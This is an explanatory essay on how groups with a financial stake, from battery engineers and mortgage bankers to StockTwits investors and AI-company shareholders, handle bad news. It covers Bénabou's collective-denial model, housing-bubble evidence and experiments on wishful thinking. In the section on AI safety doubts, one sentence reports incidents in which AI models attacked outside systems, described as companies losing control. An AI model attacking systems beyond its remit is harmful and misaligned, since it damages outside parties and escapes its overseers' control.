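# How communities with a financial stake in a technology respond to evidence that it is failing

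## How a financial stake can change what a group believes and says

People who build a technology, invest in it or trade its tokens often know more about it than outsiders do. They also have a financial stake in it, such as a holding, salary or contract that loses value if others come to think it is failing. Economists and psychologists have studied how groups with such stakes handle bad news in mortgage banks, in companies that later collapsed and in laboratory experiments. The question now matters for the AI industry too, because many of the people who describe AI models' abilities and dangers to the public own shares in the companies that sell them.

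An invented example shows why the question is hard. Ten engineers at a start-up have spent three years on a battery that should charge in five minutes. Each has shares that will vest, or become their own, in eighteen months. One Friday, a test shows that a third of the cells lose most of their capacity after a few hundred charges. Nobody mentions the result at Monday's meeting, and that week the company writes to investors that the battery is on schedule.

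An outsider who reads the note cannot tell what led to it. One possible explanation is sorting. Engineers who thought five-minute charging was impossible may never have applied, or may have left after the first prototype, so the ten who remain would be hopeful even if nobody owned a share. In a 2005 model by the economist Eric Van den Steen, a manager with a strong vision attracts workers who already share it. Bénabou (2013) contrasts this model with his own in *Groupthink*.

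The ten may instead hold a motivated belief, which is a sincere belief shaped by what the holder wants to be true. They read the result, remember that the test rig had problems in the spring, and conclude that the cells are fine. Or some of them may be practicing strategic silence, in which they think the battery will not succeed but don't say so because they would lose money, a job or their colleagues' goodwill.

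Selective exposure, the habit of choosing sources that confirm what one already believes, contributes to these effects. An engineer who doesn't open a test report never has to explain away its results. Private investors also avoid bad news. According to research that Bénabou cites, many more of them check their holdings online when share prices are rising than when they are falling. On message boards such as StockTwits, a shareholder can choose to follow only other optimists. These effects also reinforce one another. If three doubters on a team of ten keep quiet, the other seven see no disagreement and have less reason to re-examine the evidence.

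### Telling the routes apart

What people do with their own money when they expect nobody to watch is good evidence of what they believe. Someone who praises a product in public but quietly sells the shares is hiding a doubt, while someone who buys more probably believes the praise. Many managers in the mortgage-bond business seem to have believed it, since they bought houses near the peak of the market before 2008. Bénabou uses this test to argue against the idea that fear of the boss explains most corporate disasters. If it did, employees' private doubts should show up afterwards in their unmonitored actions, and in many cases they do not. Employees of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. They could have moved the money out at nearly any point, but most never did. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees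 held 30% of the stock until the last day.

Keeping company shares is weaker evidence of sincere belief than buying them. Some Enron employees may never have looked at how their pension money was invested, and others may have worried that selling would seem disloyal. Private trades also don't show where a belief came from, since a company can fill with sincere optimists either because optimists are more likely to join and stay or because employees come to believe what they hope is true.

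When people hide their doubts for strategic reasons, what they say under their own names differs from what they say anonymously. Testing for this difference requires comparing similar people. Anonymous forums attract people with a grievance, so a careful researcher asks the same staff twice or randomly chooses who answers anonymously. If people remain optimistic when their answers are confidential, strategic silence cannot be the whole explanation. In a lecture in *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, Bénabou (2021) describes one such case, a study by Huffman, Raymond and Shvets of 239 store managers who competed each quarter for bonuses worth up to 150% of base salary. The researchers asked the managers to predict their next rank, paid them for accuracy and kept the answers from their employer, which removed the usual reasons to bluff. The predictions were still more optimistic than the managers' own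 records justified, and 68% of the managers remembered a recent rank as better than it had been. The study shows that sincere overoptimism can persist despite experience and feedback, but it does not show how common this is among groups such as shareholders, because the managers were judging themselves rather than a product.

Sorting is the hardest explanation to rule out, because people choose their employers and investments. An experimenter can rule it out by assigning stakes at random. Optimists are then no more likely than pessimists to receive one, so any later difference in belief must come from the stake itself. Experiments of this kind have found that people's forecasts are biased towards the outcome that pays them, even when they are also paid for accuracy. Outside the laboratory, a researcher has to look for chance events that have the same effect, such as a vesting date that happens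 to fall just before bad news for some employees and just after it for others.

### Doubts about capability and doubts about safety

The failed cells in the battery example raise a capability doubt, which is a doubt that the technology works or will improve as promised. A safety doubt is a doubt that people can build or use the technology without serious harm. A financial stake affects these two kinds of doubt differently.

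Doubt about whether a technology works lowers the value of the company selling it directly, since a battery that fails will not sell. AI shares have fallen on roughly this kind of news. On 4 December 2026, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by nearly 8% after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was behind its internal revenue targets. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) gives a second cause, a report that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing, so the fall is only a loose measure of doubt about OpenAI. Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026) describes an earlier drop in October, when a report put OpenAI's annualized revenue well below what investors had believed. Revenue is an imperfect stand-in for capability, but investors treat it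 as a sign of whether customers find the product worth paying for.

Safety doubts are stranger, because anyone who warns that a product is too powerful is also claiming that it is powerful. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, reports that the finance columnist Matt Levine calls this "business negging". Another sceptic, Marcus, points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the valuation of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, leapt after the company called its Mythos model too dangerous to release, and that Anthropic released the model with added guardrails two months later. This sequence fits his suspicion, but it fits an honest warning followed by better safeguards equally well.

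*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised a more careful version of the argument from a discussion among TechCrunch editors. Kirsten Korosec argued that many researchers and executives may be truly worried, but that their warnings still serve the companies' commercial interest. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents, in which models attacked outside systems, looked more like companies losing control than like advertising. Anthony Ha distinguished executives who warn and stay from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and so made a career sacrifice for his opinion.

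Some evidence suggests that safety doubts need not lower a company's share price. On 30 November 2026, shortly after its stock began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to use AI against encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, but investors may have been responding to them rather than to the delay, and one morning's trading is not enough to tell which.

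Anthropic filed to go public while warning investors of grave risks from AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found over 90 pages of risk factors in the prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Every company has to list its risks in this way, so the list is weak evidence of what anyone there privately thinks. Anthropic reveals more elsewhere in the filing, where it admits that its success depends in large part on building the best models, and that capabilities may then advance faster than the matching safety measures. It also says that the returns on safety spending are unclear (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). In June 2026, Stan noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI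 risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had called for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed to go public, all in the same fortnight.

Doubts about a technology's safety can also hurt its shareholders. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI shares fell in September 2026 on calls for a slowdown, and that SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a very large holding in OpenAI, lost as much as 13%. Safety doubts probably cost shareholders money when they threaten to halt sales or development, and little when they only make the product sound powerful. A stakeholder who publicly doubts what the technology can do is therefore nearly always speaking against their own interest, but whether this is true of a safety warning depends on how the warning would affect the share price.

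### A model of collective denial

In a 2013 paper, the Princeton economist Bénabou models when one person's wishful thinking makes a colleague's more likely. To isolate motivated belief, he assumes that nobody lies or fears the boss, and that everyone sees the same news. This last assumption rules out herding, because nobody can learn anything by watching the others.

The model runs over three dates. At date 0 a group of *n* people receives news σ about a shared project. The news is good (H) with probability *q* and bad (L) with probability 1 − *q*. The project's expected value θ is θ_H after good news and a lower θ_L after bad news. Each person then decides, consciously or not, whether to accept bad news or deny it and remember it as good. Person *i* accepts bad news with probability λⁱ, which is 1 for a complete realist and 0 for a complete denier. Denial may make a person slightly worse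 off, mentally or practically, by an amount *m*.

At date 1 each person either puts effort into the project (*eⁱ* = 1), at a cost *c*, or stops (*eⁱ* = 0). Meanwhile everyone lives with hope or dread about how things will end, and *s* measures how much those feelings matter. At date 2 the project pays out, and person *i* receives

U₂ⁱ = θ[α*eⁱ* + (1 − α)*e⁻ⁱ*],

where *e⁻ⁱ* is the average effort of the others. The weight α is the part of a person's fate that depends on his own choice, and 1 − α is the part that depends on everyone else's. For the ten battery engineers 1 − α is large, since no single engineer can do much to move the share price.

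Self-deception has a limit in the model. People know their own habits, and a habitual denier who remembers good news has to allow for the chance that the news was bad. His confidence in the hopeful memory is

r(λⁱ) = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − λⁱ)],

which equals *q* for a complete denier and 1 for a complete realist. With δ as the rate at which people discount the future, the net gain from denying bad news comes to

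−m − δ[c − (δ + s)αθ_L] + δs·r(λⁱ)[(1 − α)λ⁻ⁱθ_L + θ_H − θ_L].

The first two terms are the loss from denial, which is mostly effort that a realist would have saved. The last term is the value of hope. Other people affect the result only through λ⁻ⁱ, the rate at which they accept bad news, which is multiplied by θ_L. The sign of θ_L therefore determines whether one person's denial makes denial by others more or less likely.

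If θ_L is negative, carrying on after bad news does harm. A realist among deniers knows that his colleagues are adding to his losses, which makes the truth harder to face and pushes him towards denial too. If θ_L is positive, carrying on still helps the group after bad news, as when a losing sports team keeps trying. Colleagues who ignore the news then reduce his losses, which makes the truth easier to accept. The paper uses the term "Mutually Assured Delusion principle" for this pattern, in which denial spreads when it harms others but limits itself when it helps them.

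Some invented numbers illustrate the harmful case. Let δ = 1, m = 0, q = 0.9, θ_H = 1, θ_L = −2, α = ¼, c = 0.1 and s = 0.4. One engineer has received bad news and compares accepting it with denying it.

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer denies | Gain from denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Colleagues deny | −2.10 | −1.82 | +0.28 |

If everyone accepts the news, everyone stops and nobody loses anything more. An engineer who denied it alone would spend 0.1 on effort and lose 0.5 at the end (a quarter of 2) in exchange for hope worth 0.4, leaving him 0.2 worse off than if he had accepted it. If the other nine deny the news, a realist loses 1.5 through their efforts whatever he does, and dreading that loss in advance takes away another 0.6, for a total of −2.10. A denier loses more money, 2.1 including his effort, but he escapes the dread and enjoys hope worth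 0.28 in the meantime, so he ends up better off than the realist, at −1.82.

Both patterns therefore sustain themselves. The same ten people, with the same shares and the same test result, can settle into shared realism or shared denial, although in denial each of them is worse off by 1.82. According to the paper this happens when

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

and *s* lies in a middle range. Here the two sides are 0.3 and 1.5, and the range runs from about 0.27 to 0.60. Now change only θ_L, from −2 to +0.2. A habitual denier gains 0.31 from denial if his colleagues accept the news and 0.26 if they deny it. With numbers like these he still denies, but his colleagues' denial has weakened the pull instead of creating it.

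The model predicts that collective denial becomes more likely as each member's payoff depends more on what the others do and as members have fewer ways out. Employees with shares they cannot yet sell are in this position. For some values in the model, a person who would never deceive himself alone always does so in a group. It also predicts that the risk is greatest for new, complex projects that usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster. Denial spreads more easily from managers to workers than from workers to managers, because a worker can lose his job over a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes rarely do the manager much harm.

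Bénabou extends the argument to markets in assets that are hard to sell, such as stakes in start-ups. Other investors' optimism leads to oversupply and a deeper crash. This makes buying more a worse idea, but it also increases the loss investors would have to admit on what they already own. When existing holdings are large compared with new purchases, the second effect can outweigh the first, and the people who have invested the most are then the least willing to accept bad news.

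The model also gives a reason to protect critics in advance. Once a group is in denial, its members may refuse to listen to a dissenter or even punish him, and someone who expects that refusal can deny bad news more confidently. Rules that protect whistleblowers or appoint a devil's advocate make the truth more likely to resurface anyway, so denial is less worthwhile from the start. In the harmful case, the paper finds that committing to realism always makes a group better off on average, as judged before any news arrives.

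It is less certain how far real groups behave like this. The strength of hope and dread is hard to measure, and where the model allows both realism and denial, it does not predict which one a given company will fall into. In a laboratory experiment by Oprea and Yuksel, which Bénabou describes in his lecture, participants took an intelligence test and estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half. After 45 seconds, some could also watch the estimate of a partner from the same half. Pessimists raised their estimates towards those of optimists, but optimists did not systematically lower theirs. The shift was strongest among low scorers, whose estimates became less accurate as a result, and it disappeared when the groups had nothing to do with intelligence. The experiment shows that wishful belief can spread, but it does not test the model's central condition, that group members can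 harm one another by being wrong.

An experiment by Kogan, Schneider and Weber, covered in the same lecture, more closely resembled a company with shareholders. Teams of six competed for a prize, and members could trade assets that paid out depending on whether their team won or lost. Betting against their own team would have been prudent insurance, but the market raised overoptimism further, particularly after bad news. Talk among stakeholders can evidently also correct a shared error. *Are Biases Contagious?* (Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) found that conversation reduced motivated beliefs, even among people who shared the same bias, as long as nobody had seen outside opinions beforehand. When participants had a range of outside opinions to draw on, the motivated beliefs survived the conversation.

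### How much weight a stakeholder's word deserves

An outsider usually cannot observe stakeholders' private trades or anonymous opinions and has to judge from what they say in public. To do so, the outsider can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In an invented example, if a product works, stakeholders speak well of it with probability 0.95 and voice doubt with probability 0.05. If it fails, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The outsider initially considers the product equally likely to work or fail.

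If one stakeholder praises the product, the outsider's estimate of the probability that it works rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6), or 61%. If the stakeholder voices doubt, the outsider's estimate of the probability that it fails rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. Doubt shifts the estimate more because stakeholders often praise the product whether or not it works but rarely voice doubt unless it fails.

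Stakeholders' praise is still evidence that the product works, so their stake is a reason to check the claim, not proof that it is false. Their praise may even be better evidence than an outsider's. Suppose a commentator who owns no shares and knows little about the product would praise it with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.5 if it fails. If the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, his praise raises the probability that it works only to 55%. The insider's knowledge matters more here than the commentator's independence, but the reverse would be true if the insider were biased enough or the commentator well enough informed.

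Praise from ten stakeholders is stronger evidence than praise from one only to the extent that they judge independently. If ten stakeholders judged separately and all praised the product, the probability that it works would rise to 99%. A failing product would win praise from all ten only about six times in a thousand. But the battery engineers saw the same test, own the same shares, work for the same manager and heard each other speak. If the other nine merely repeated the first, their praise adds no information, and the probability that the product works is still 61%.

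Copying can even leave a group with less information than its members would have gathered alone. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) shows that when checking for oneself takes a little effort or money, people who can see what others chose may not bother, and may then make worse decisions than if they had seen nobody's choice. Bénabou notes that in laboratory tests people tend to trust their own information more than this theory assumes, which makes such cascades fairly rare and short-lived. The engineers' opinions would move together even without copying, because one falling share price gives all ten the same reason to hope or to keep quiet.

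Whether members of a group judged independently matters most when one of them dissents. Suppose that nine engineers praise the battery and one doubts it. If all ten judged independently, the probability that the battery works is 89%. If the nine are repeating a single opinion and only the dissenter judged independently, the probability is 17%.

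## Mortgage bankers before the 2008 crash

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. During the boom, banks expanded securitisation, in which they bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. The bundles lost much of their value when borrowers stopped paying, and the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression followed. A US government commission concluded in 2011 that "alarm bells were clanging" inside financial institutions in the years before the collapse. If the people who built and sold these products recognised the warnings and carried on, the crisis was a large-scale case of strategic silence.

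Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what mortgage bankers did with their own homes. A trader who expects house prices to crash has good reason to sell a spare house, or at least not to buy another, whatever he tells clients.

### What the managers bought and sold

The researchers drew names at random from the public list of people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They included extra people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, and continued until they had 400 managers whose property records they could trace. The most common job titles were vice president, senior vice president and managing director. These managers priced and traded mortgage securities but did not run their firms.

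Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with two groups who had no inside view of the mortgage market. The first was 400 share analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom. The second was 400 lawyers from outside real estate, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least held back from buying. The table shows how often homeowners in each group bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one, and how often they sold a home without replacing it.

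| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or traded up, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought or traded up, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought or traded up, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold without replacing, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold without replacing, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold without replacing, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

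The managers bought more than either the analysts or the lawyers in all three years and showed no sign of getting out early. After the researchers adjusted for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts in 2005 was about 7 purchases per 100 homeowners, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The adjusted gap with the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance in each year. These results are fairly good evidence that the managers were no more cautious than outsiders, but weaker evidence that they were keener to buy.

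An insider who understood the bubble should have been most careful where it was largest. Prices in Los Angeles rose by over 170% and then fell by over 40%, a much larger swing than in New York. Yet in 2004 and 2005 the managers in Southern California made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than the analysts there, while the gap in New York was about 6. The Californian comparison included only 52 people, so the exact size of its gap is unreliable.

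Cheng and colleagues also calculated how each person's housing trades from 2000 to 2010 turned out, compared with keeping the homes they had at the start. All three groups would have done better not to trade. By this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Among the managers, the 161 who worked for issuers of mortgage securities did 6 points worse than the 239 who worked for investors. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest did nearly 7 points worse than managers at the firms whose shares held up best.

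In these last comparisons, the managers closest to the product lost the most on their homes, as one would expect if they believed what their firms were telling investors about house prices. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sellers knew the housing market was unsound and kept quiet to protect their bonuses, since such people would have protected their own houses too.

### Objections to the housing test

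People buy homes to live in and to show off, as well as to invest, so a manager who foresaw a crash might still have wanted to buy one. The managers could also afford to, since their average income at the time of purchase was about 37% higher during the boom than in the years before it.

Cheng and colleagues partly met this objection by setting first homes aside, since people often buy those when they marry or have children. They also compared purchase prices with incomes. A manager who knew that his bonuses were about to stop should have bought a home that was modest relative to his current pay. Instead, the managers' average purchase rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, much like the analysts' rise from 2.9 to 3.1. This test is rough because the income figures come from mortgage applications, which probably leave out some pay. The managers' later sales are stronger evidence. In 2007 and 2008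 they sold the homes they had bought in 2004–2006 at an unusually high rate, though the difference appeared mainly among those who had lost their jobs. People who had knowingly overpaid for years of enjoyment would have planned to stay longer.

The managers might also have bought houses while leaving the risk to somebody else. If so, they would probably have borrowed more heavily, or bought in states where a lender cannot easily pursue a defaulter's other assets. They did neither to any noticeable extent, and the typical loan stayed at about 80% of the purchase price in all the groups. The researchers could not tell whether any of the managers had bet against housing through the financial markets. They argue that such bets were difficult and expensive, which makes it unlikely that many managers hedged this way but does not rule it out.

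Another objection is that the sample leaves out chief executives and other top staff, who may have known more. Cheng and colleagues reply that middle managers made many of the important decisions and were closer to the market. They cite the 2012 case of JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive learned relatively late how large his traders' positions had become. This is a good reason to study middle managers, but it doesn't show what their bosses believed.

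The most serious gap in this evidence is that the managers' decisions about their own houses don't show what they believed about the products they sold. A banker could know that a particular bundle was full of bad loans, sell it anyway and still expect prices in his own suburb to keep rising. Lawsuits after the crash turned up emails in which bankers, mostly people involved in issuing the securities, derided them as garbage. Cheng and colleagues accept that their method cannot isolate beliefs about subprime loans, the loans to risky borrowers that failed first. The same person may therefore have been sincere about house prices while deliberately keeping quiet about a bad product. Believing that prices would rise would have made it easier to keep quiet, because a bad loan does little damage while the borrower can still sell the house at a profit.

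It is also uncertain how much a clear-headed person could have foreseen. An early draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong's *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2012), included another comparison group of lawyers who specialised in real estate. The lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did, which suggests that some knowledge of property helped. But the researchers called that draft preliminary, and in the published article they accept that someone who rationally weighed all the managers' information might still have missed the bubble.

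### Does owning something change what people believe about it?

The managers' home purchases cannot show whether their jobs made them optimistic or whether optimists chose those jobs. Experiments that assign participants a financial stake can distinguish between these explanations, but their results have been less consistent than the early studies suggested.

Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, studied how owning something affects what people learn about it. Hirshman (2020) describes the design in *Three Essays on Financial Decision-Making*. Participants chose three of six goods that looked identical. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising in price in any period, which participants did not know, and they watched all six prices move over 15 periods. After each period they estimated the chance of rising for all six goods, including the three they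 did not own, and the researchers rewarded honest estimates for each. Because participants knew nothing about the goods at the start, their choice of what to own was effectively random. The results showed the same pattern when the researchers assigned the goods instead.

After a price rise, owners became more optimistic than non-owners, as a theory of wishful thinking would predict, but after a price fall they became more pessimistic. They overreacted to news in both directions, while their estimates for goods they did not own stayed close to Bayes' rule. The researchers attributed this to attention, because people watch what they own more closely and read too much into its latest movements. Chicago Booth Review's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own* reports that, in a related test, good reviews of a charger roughly doubled the gap between what owners would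 accept for it and what others would pay, and bad reviews eliminated the gap. In a later experiment, Hirshman again found that owners read more into price movements than non-owners, although participants underreacted to news overall.

Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, asked more directly whether people discount bad financial news. His test uses an equation that extends Bayes' rule. If π is a person's belief that the good outcome will happen and π′ is the belief after one more piece of news, then

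logit(π′) = δ·logit(π) + γ_good·log[q/(1 − q)] after good news,

logit(π′) = δ·logit(π) − γ_bad·log[q/(1 − q)] after bad news,

where logit(π) = log[π/(1 − π)] and *q* is the chance that a piece of news points the right way. A person who follows Bayes' rule has δ, γ_good and γ_bad all equal to 1. Someone who discounts bad news has a γ_bad smaller than γ_good.

Suppose *q* is 5/8, as in the experiment, and an investor starts at 50%. One piece of bad news should lower him to 37.5%. If he gives bad news half its proper weight (γ_bad = 0.5), he falls only to about 44%. Five good and five bad signals would leave a Bayesian at 50% but raise this investor to 78%. Even a moderate bias like this could keep a company's shareholders confident through years of mixed results.

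Barron looked for it in 222 participants in London and Berlin. Each saw coloured balls drawn from one of two urns and, after every draw, estimated which urn it was. For some participants one urn meant a prize of £10 and the other 10p, while the rest received 10p either way. Everyone could also earn money for accuracy. Barron corrected the answers for hedging, since a cautious person might bet against the urn he wanted, to win something in either case.

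He found no bias towards good news. Both weights were close to 1, with or without a prize at stake. The average did not hide a sizeable group of optimists offset by an equal number of pessimists. He also directly compared the beliefs of people who had the same information but different stakes, and of people for whom equally strong evidence was good news in one case and bad in the other. None of the 45 comparisons showed a significant difference.

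Studies disagree about whether people respond more to good news or bad news. By Barron's count, three economics studies found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news, and four besides his own found no difference. Most psychologists report a bias towards good news, though critics dispute their methods. Barron's £10 stakes are far smaller than a banker's bonus, but he cites a study by Coutts that raised the stakes to $80 and found no evidence that the larger stakes mattered.

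### Wishful thinking under threat

Participants in Barron's experiment could win or miss a prize but faced no threat. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, studied people who did. In their basic task, participants saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in later versions, a loss of money. The answer had no effect on the shock or loss, and a correct answer could earn a bonus, so participants did best by reporting what they saw.

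If people see what they want to see, they should recognise a pattern less often when it threatens them. The table shows the difference in accuracy between safe and threatening patterns.

| Participants | Task | What they might suffer | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of 10p or £5 | 16.5 |
| 426 | General lean of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
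| 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of 50p | about 14 |
| 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Missing a gain of 50p | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. The gap widened when the evidence was harder to read. It was no smaller among participants who correctly answered that their responses could not cause the loss, so a superstition about controlling the outcome does not explain it.

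The last two rows come from one experiment in which both groups could expect the same earnings, but Engelmann and colleagues described the outcomes to one group as losses and to the other as gains. Only the group told about losses showed wishful thinking. The other group was slightly pessimistic, which may have been hedging, since the pessimism was weaker among people who liked taking risks. The difference between the groups would explain why Barron and others who offered prizes found so little wishful thinking. It also fits the failed replication of a 2011 study by Mayraz, which reported that people's forecasts leaned towards the outcome that paid them. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez later found the opposite.

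Some of the disagreement may also come from how the question is asked. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Krizan and Windschitl pooled the results of many studies and found that people tend to predict the outcome they want, but they found no such bias when people stated their confidence or a probability. A shareholder who predicts success may therefore be less optimistic when asked for the odds.

In their first three experiments, Engelmann and colleagues multiplied the bonus for a correct answer by between 20 and 200. Participants took longer and said they concentrated harder, but surprisingly their wishful thinking did not shrink. In the experiment with the largest effect, wishful thinking about a threatening pattern with an £8 bonus cost participants about 87p in expected earnings, roughly ten minutes' pay on the website where they were working.

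The dot task was different because participants had up to 40 seconds and could count. Among those who sometimes counted, a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time, and the bonus did not help them. Money seems to help when it leads people to gather better evidence, and to do little when they have only the same unclear evidence. The mortgage managers had far more than £8 at stake in their view of house prices, and it did not make them cautious.

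The bankers' situation resembled this experiment more than Barron's. They stood to lose jobs and homes, and the signs of a bubble were ambiguous, unlike the coloured balls in Barron's experiment. But waiting eight seconds for a shock is a poor stand-in for three years of a career, and the effect sizes varied too much between tasks to apply to a bank.

Another possible explanation is overreaction to news, which doesn't require wishful thinking. Most news about house prices was good until 2006. People who owned homes and worked with mortgages would have followed that news closely and, if they behaved like the owners in the ownership experiment, would have expected too much more good news. When prices fall, owners who overreact should lose confidence faster than everyone else, while wishful thinkers should stay confident. The managers did sell slightly more homes than the other groups in 2007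 and 2008, but so many of them had lost their jobs that the sales don't show which explanation is right.

### Did optimists choose the job?

Sorting could also explain the managers' home purchases, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish between the possible reasons the managers missed the crash.

One of their comparisons covers 78 managers and 136 analysts who worked at the same 19 firms. The managers still bought more homes than the analysts in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, though the difference in 2004–2005 could have been due to chance. Optimists joining particular firms therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but people may also have sorted themselves between departments of the same bank.

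Sorting matters only if some people are persistently more hopeful than others, and the experiments on threat suggest that they are. When Engelmann and colleagues split each participant's trials in half, the correlation between wishful thinking in the two halves was about 0.5. Sorting may also have affected their first experiment, because the invitation mentioned electric shocks. The researchers suspect that it drew people who were not very afraid of shocks, which would help explain why the effect there was so small.

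Pay in stock options gives employees a particularly strong reason to sort themselves by optimism. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it is worth money only if the share price rises above that level. A company whose shares trade at $10 might offer recruits either $20,000 in cash or options to buy 10,000 shares at $10 each. A recruit who sees a 50% chance that the shares will reach $20, and otherwise expects them to fall, values the options at $50,000, while one who sees a 10% chance values them at $10,000. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, recruits who put the chance above 20% take the options and those who put it lower take the cash.

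If the company offers only options, the doubters will tend to work elsewhere. A survey a year later would then find the staff confident about the share price, even if holding the options had changed nobody's mind. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to ask recruits what they expected before they accepted the offer, and again once they owned the options.

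## Investor forums and short sellers

An investor can join a group of optimists with much less effort than a recruit can, because an investor only has to choose whom to read. StockTwits, a social network for investors, has a newsfeed that shows users the posts of everyone they follow. In *Echo Chambers*, Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023) used the site's records to measure selective exposure among 400,000 users with good financial reasons to want accurate news.

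The site suits such a study because users label their own opinions. They can mark a post as bullish if they expect a price to rise, or bearish if they expect it to fall. They cannot delete old posts, so their bad calls stay on record. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Cookson and colleagues describe 33 million labelled posts, written between 2013 and mid-2020, about 1,208 shares, indexes and other assets. They counted a user as a bull on a stock if at least 90% of the user's posts about it that day were bullish, and as a bear if at least 90% were bearish. They then tracked whom the user followed over the next 50 days.

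| New accounts followed, per declaration | After declaring as a bull | After declaring as a bear |
|---|---|---|
| Bulls on the same stock | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Bears on the same stock | 0.026 | 0.095 |

Bulls were about five times as likely as bears to follow a bull. As a result, over 50 days a bull saw 62 more bullish messages about the stock than a bear did, and 24 fewer bearish ones. On a typical day, about 95% of the people posting in a bull's newsfeed were also bullish. A bear's newsfeed was still 65% bullish, because bulls write about four-fifths of the labelled posts on the site.

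Some of this could reflect the day's news or the temperament of particular users. To account for the news, Cookson and colleagues compared bulls and bears on the same stock on the same day, and the difference remained large. When they compared posts by the same user about the same stock at different times, the effect fell by roughly half. Lasting differences between users, a form of sorting, probably explain much of that drop.

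Professional investors showed the habit too, though about 29% less strongly than users who gave no level of experience. Users who said they had just traded showed it more strongly. A bull who announced a purchase was roughly twice as likely to seek out other bulls as one who only gave an opinion, and a bear who announced a sale was about three times as likely to seek out other bears. Someone who has sold all his shares no longer loses money if the price falls, so he seems to be reading more to defend his decision than in hope of a payout. Cookson and colleagues likewise note that wishful thinking cannot fully explain why pessimists gather.

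Around earnings announcements, when everyone receives the same new figures, the tendency of bulls and bears to follow like-minded users nearly doubled. Price movements that contradicted a user's view weakened this tendency. If a stock fell in the days after a bull's post, he became less likely to follow more bulls over the next few weeks, and bears reacted the same way to a rise.

The opinions were poor guides to returns. Relative to the market, stocks did about 1.9 percentage points worse after bullish posts than after bearish ones, measured over five trading days beginning two days after the post. The gap was 2.3 points for users whose newsfeeds had been unanimous for the previous month and about 1.4 points for users who had seen an even split. These figures don't show whether users lost money, because StockTwits is not a trading platform and, as a University of Colorado Boulder article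 points out, the researchers could not see actual trades.

### Did the newsfeed change anyone's mind?

Bulls who filled their StockTwits newsfeeds with other bulls in the first ten days went on to repeat their opinion on nearly twice as many days as bulls who did not. But users chose their own newsfeeds, and Cookson and colleagues accept that either the newsfeed strengthened the belief or the strongest believers built such newsfeeds. The result for traders has the same weakness, because a person who becomes surer of a stock may buy it and look for others who agree in the same week. Comparing him with his own earlier posts does not solve this, since his confidence has changed in the meantime.

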